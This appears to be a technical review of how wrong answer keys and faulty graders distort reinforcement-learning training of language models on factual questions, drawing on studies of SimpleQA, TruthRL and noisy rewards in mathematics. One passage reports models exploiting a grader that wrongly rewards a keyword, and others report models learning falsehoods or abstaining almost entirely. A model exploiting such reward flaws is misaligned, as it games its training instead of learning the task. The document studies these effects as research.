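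A model that rarely gives the false answer may still give it at some point in training. If it has a 2% chance of saying 1932 on each attempt, it has a 15% chance of matching the wrong key at least once in eight attempts. If training returns to the question eight times, with eight attempts each time, the chance rises to 73%. After the first match, the model becomes slightly more likely to give the false answer again.

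The most harmful errors in an answer key are therefore plausible ones. A model will almost never produce a random typing error, but it may well give a date that is one year off or repeat a mistake that the key took from a web page in the model's training data. Many of SimpleQA's wrong keys could be of this kind, since most of its questions rely on Wikipedia.

The last row of the table shows a different harm. No answer matches the false key, but the two abstentions score higher than the six true answers, so the model learns to say "I don't know" to a question it can answer correctly.

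Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy the reference answers, is more vulnerable to wrong answer keys than reinforcement learning. It teaches every false answer in the key, even ones the model would never have given. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning quickly fitted the training answers but did little to improve recall of other facts.

### Training on the hardest questions

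Selecting questions that models got wrong raises the share of wrong answer keys. Yang and colleagues' results give developers a reason to select questions this way.

The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO. The models answered closed-book and without reasoning, and earned a reward only for a correct answer. The researchers removed test questions that asked about the same fact as a training question, so memorised training answers could not raise the test score. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 22.8% to 36.9% for OLMo-2-7B and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. The models had probably learned few new facts. Given 256 attempts per question, the original models could find most of the same answers, so training had mainly made stored facts easier to retrieve.

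The hardest training questions helped most. Before training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question, and all 128 were wrong for about 18% of the questions. Training on those questions alone produced about 83% of the gain from training on the full set. The models occasionally found a correct answer during training, and the reward made that answer more common. The researchers advise developers to favour these questions.

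A question with a wrong key looks the same at the start, because a model that knows the correct answer is also marked wrong 128 times. If 3% of the keys were wrong and the model matched none of them in 128 attempts, they would all fall in this hardest 18% and make up a sixth of it. The training that reinforces a rarely recalled correct answer would also reinforce a rarely given false answer that matches the key. Yang and colleagues didn't test for this. Their large gains suggest that wrong keys didn't ruin the training overall, but a test on other facts can't show whether the model learned particular false answers.

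For part of its training data, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* keeps only questions where its starting model matched the answer key in some but not all of eight attempts. This should remove most of the wrong keys that the model never matches, but it leaves those that the model sometimes matches, which are the ones that can teach it something false.

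### Nobody has measured this on SimpleQA

SimpleQA was the exception in Yang and colleagues' study. After the models were trained on some of its questions, their accuracy on the rest went from 5.4% to 4.7% for Llama, from 3.6% to 4.3% for OLMo and from 4.2% to 3.9% for Qwen. The researchers think the models were right too rarely to earn enough rewards. At OpenAI's estimated error rate, about 60 of the 2,000 training questions would have been faulty. But the study didn't compare these results with training on corrected keys, and accuracy changed too little to show what effect those 60 had.

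No one appears to have published a measurement of how errors in SimpleQA's answer key affect training. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a capable model on the same questions, one with the original key and one with a corrected key, then asking both about the facts that were wrong in the original. Until someone does this, the argument that these errors do harm rests on the derivation above and on analogy with other experiments.

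### Graders that reject true answers

A grader that rejects a true answer because of its wording has much the same effect as a wrong key. Yang and colleagues normally used a language model as the grader, but when they rewarded only exact matches with the key, most of the gain on Natural Questions disappeared.

| Model | Before training | Exact-match rewards | Language-model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
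| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% | 32.1% | 46.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 22.8% | 24.2% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 25.1% | 34.1% |

The better grader also made mistakes. In a sample of 200 answers, it rejected 16 of the 120 that people judged correct and accepted none that people judged wrong. Training still worked well, so it can evidently succeed with a grader that rejects about 13% of correct answers, at least when the only penalty for a rejection is a lost reward. The comparison with wrong keys is imperfect, because a model can often avoid a rejection over wording by rephrasing its answer, but it can match a wrong key only by giving a false answer.

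Rejecting a correct answer matters more when the reward penalizes wrong answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It compared this with a two-valued reward, which also gave −1 for abstaining. The table gives closed-book results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over CRAG and three other question sets.

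| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the keys | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Reward that penalises abstention | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reward that leaves abstention neutral | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing lacked this kind of comparison. The same model, trained on the same questions, stopped abstaining under one scoring rule but abstained on almost half of the questions under the neutral rule. The neutral rule lowered accuracy by 5.7 points and removed about two thirds of the errors.

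Wei, Yang and colleagues then replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based one and trained the model again, letting it read retrieved documents. The model trained with the original grader had answered 56.6% of CRAG's questions correctly and 19.4% incorrectly. The model trained with the rule-based grader answered almost none correctly and 3.6% incorrectly, so it must have abstained on about 96%.

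The threshold formula offers an explanation. With a penalty of 1, if the grader rejects more than half of all true answers, a model no longer improves its expected score by answering, even when it is certain. A strict grading rule could well reject that many answers from a model that answers in sentences, but the researchers don't report how often it did, so this explanation remains an inference. The result shows that faulty grades can make a model stop answering almost entirely. It doesn't suggest that a 3% rate of wrong keys would do so, because with this penalty, answers the model is certain of stop improving its expected score only when half of the keys are wrong.

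Some training methods classify certain questions in advance as ones the model can't answer. For some of their comparisons, Wei, Yang and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question. If none matched the key, they classed the question as outside the model's knowledge and trained the model to say "I don't know". If the key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer all 256 times is also trained to say "I don't know". Their grader is instructed to treat the key as always correct, so it would not catch the mistake.

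### False statements inside rewarded answers

The best evidence that rewards can teach a model falsehoods comes from an experiment with correct answer keys. A model that reasons before answering may write several false statements before it reaches the correct answer, and the reward then reinforces the whole response. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studied whether models learn these false statements.

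One study trained six open models with GRPO on 3,609 questions from TriviaQA and 3,609 from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories and articles. The researchers extracted false statements from the rewarded responses and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the falsehood as one option. They then tested versions of the model saved before and after the reward on these questions. After the reward, models chose the falsehood 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements from questions that the models never trained on, the rise was 0.17 points.

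The effect was generally strongest on questions that the model rarely got right. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this is because a lone success in a group gets a large advantage, as in the bridge example. Models learned false statements almost as well when they had gone on to retract them as when they had not. A second round of training did not remove what they had learned. When one of the options was "none of the above", models chose it 7.23 points less often after the reward.

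A wrong key rewards a false final answer, so it could plausibly have a stronger effect than a passing remark in the reasoning. But Atmakuru and Goyal caution that choosing a falsehood from a list is different from stating it unprompted. They also used the language model GPT-4.1-mini to decide which statements were false, though the comparison with questions not used in training makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to that model's mistakes.

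### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Some researchers train models to state a confidence with each answer instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses a reward of the form

correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and the confidence lies between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which is lowest on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being correct. The paper reports that ordinary reinforcement learning makes calibration worse, while this reward improves it and keeps accuracy high. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same formula and also uses the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

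A few wrong keys should do less harm under this reward than under a large fixed penalty. If the grader accepts an answer with probability u, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of u. The expected reward is then u², which is never negative, so the model has no incentive to abstain. With 3% wrong keys, a model that is certain of the truth would learn to state 97% confidence. With 10%, it would learn to state 90%, whereas a fixed penalty of 9 would have reduced the expected reward for answering to zero. The model can still learn to give the false answer in a wrong key with high confidence, if it can produce that answer. Neither paper appears to have tested wrong keys.

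### Experiments with noisy rewards in mathematics

Researchers have studied wrong rewards much more closely in mathematics and programming, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Lv and colleagues rewarded wrong answers instead of right ones on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Shao and colleagues reported that a model trained entirely on wrong keys came within 5% of one trained on correct keys.

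Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the answer keys that Shao and colleagues had treated as wrong and found that many were correct. Those keys were the model's own answers that an automatic check had marked as incorrect, sometimes only because the answer was in a different form or the original key listed one of several solutions. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data for such reasons and trained the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the remaining 12,769 problems. It now scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct keys, and no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

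The table compares the losses that different errors caused.

| Error in the rewards | Task | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards reversed on 40% of questions | Mathematics | 3.8 |
| Right answers rejected by a rule-based grader | Mathematics | 2.6 |
| 10% of keys wrong | Mathematics | 1.5 |
| All keys wrong | Mathematics | 8.5 to 10.0 |
| 62% of keys wrong through human error | Database queries | 5.7 to 12.1 |

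*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, argues that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning down. In theory, they multiply the useful signal by 1 minus the rate of wrongly accepted answers minus the rate of wrongly rejected ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether learning collapses above some level of noise, and the analysis that Gupta and Joshi summarise places that threshold where this factor falls below zero. Real models can fail at lower noise levels. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions.

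Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. In another experiment in the review, a grader wrongly accepted responses containing a particular keyword, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean grader. A wrong key lies between these two cases. It rewards the same false answer every time, unlike a random error, but it applies to only one question, so the model can't use it to collect rewards on other questions.

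Zhu and Kang's wrong keys resemble those in a factual benchmark more closely than reversed rewards do, because each key specifies one false answer. Their model had produced these answers itself, so it matched the keys easily. It received 149% more reward than the model trained on correct keys, and the range of answers it tried narrowed faster. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, which is the same effect as in the bridge example, repeated across a whole training set.

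### Whether the findings carry over to facts

Random rewards have sometimes improved mathematics scores, but this may be weak evidence about factual training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) links such unreliable results to test questions in the models' training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that meaningless rewards lead Qwen2.5-Math models to recall memorized test answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) finds that random rewards do little early in a model's initial training but sometimes work well later. These results suggest that such rewards bring out abilities a model already has, but the rewards can't supply a missing fact or correct a false one.

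A more important difference is how much training on one question helps with others. A model that learns to check its algebra can use that skill on every problem, so 97 correct answer keys can outweigh three wrong ones. But knowing the year one bridge opened doesn't help a model date another, so if it learns 1932 from a wrong key, the 97 correct keys won't fix that error.

But factual training also improved how well Yang and colleagues' models recalled facts they had not trained on, and a few wrong keys should harm this general improvement about as little as they harm mathematics training. A 3% error rate would therefore probably cause a very small loss of average accuracy and a small number of specific false beliefs. In a training set of 10,000 questions, 300 keys would be wrong. If the model learned a quarter of them, it would pick up 75 falsehoods, and an accuracy test on other facts would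 not detect any of them.

### Cleaning the keys

Correcting the keys by hand has the strongest support. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 training examples from BIRD, in which a model turns an ordinary question into a database query. One researcher proposed each correction and another checked it. Five models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than the same models trained on the originals.

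Cleaning a factual set with 3% wrong keys would improve accuracy far less. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics experiments, 10% wrong keys lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, so 3% might lower it by around half a point. Cleaning is still worthwhile for a developer who wants to avoid teaching specific falsehoods. The most useful questions to check are those that a strong model consistently fails.

Better grading can also help, although it doesn't fix errors in the answer key itself. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5% of the 226,000 responses that a mathematics grader had rejected were correct. Correcting these rejections raised the trained model's accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

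### Discarding suspicious questions

It would take less work to discard a question when several strong models give the same answer and it contradicts the key. Land and Bikel's audit suggests that this would find many wrong keys, but they did not train a model on the remaining questions. No published experiment appears to have compared training on factual questions with and without this filter.

The filter would also remove some questions with correct keys. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and that strong models agree on the correct answer to 20 of those 30 but agree on a wrong answer to 20 of the other 970. The filter then discards 40 questions, half of which have correct keys that could have fixed a common mistake. It keeps the 10 wrong keys where the models disagree with one another or give the same wrong answer as the key, and these are the wrong keys a model is most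 likely to learn from.

Some training algorithms discard questions on which every sampled answer earns the same reward. This saves computing time, but it removes a question with a wrong key only while the model's answers never match that key, and a wrong key does no harm then. Zhu and Kang tested two such algorithms with half of the keys wrong, and neither did consistently better than ordinary GRPO.

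### Modelling the noise

If a developer knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, it can adjust the rewards to compensate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests two such corrections. One replaces each reward R with

(R − a) / (1 − a − b)

where a is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts and b the share of right answers that it rejects. With a at 10% and b at 20%, an accepted answer earns 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. On average, a right answer then earns exactly 1 and a wrong one exactly 0, as they would with a perfect grader. The other correction uses only b, to rescale the training updates. In mathematics, with artificial errors added at these rates, both corrections brought models close to the results of training on clean rewards.

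Zhu and Kang tested the second correction on actual wrong keys and gave it the true error rates. It brought no consistent improvement in mathematics or on database queries, where models stayed 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on corrected keys. The two results are compatible because the corrections assume that errors are random and adjust every question in the same way, so when a key is wrong, its false answer still earns more reward than the true one.

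Older methods for noisy data estimate how often one label gets swapped for another, such as "cat" for "dog". *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that these methods don't suit tasks with open-ended answers, which have no fixed list of labels. The same objection applies to questions whose answers are names or dates.

A developer can at least correct the effect on abstention by lowering the penalty. To make a model answer when it is more than t confident, despite a share e of wrong keys, the penalty should be

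p = t(1 − e) / (1 − t(1 − e))

For a target of 90%, this adjustment lowers the penalty from 9 to about 6.9 if 3% of the keys are wrong, and to about 4.3 if 10% are. Nobody seems to have tested it in training. It requires a reasonable estimate of the keys' error rate, and it would not stop a model from learning a false answer when its own answer happens to match a wrong key.
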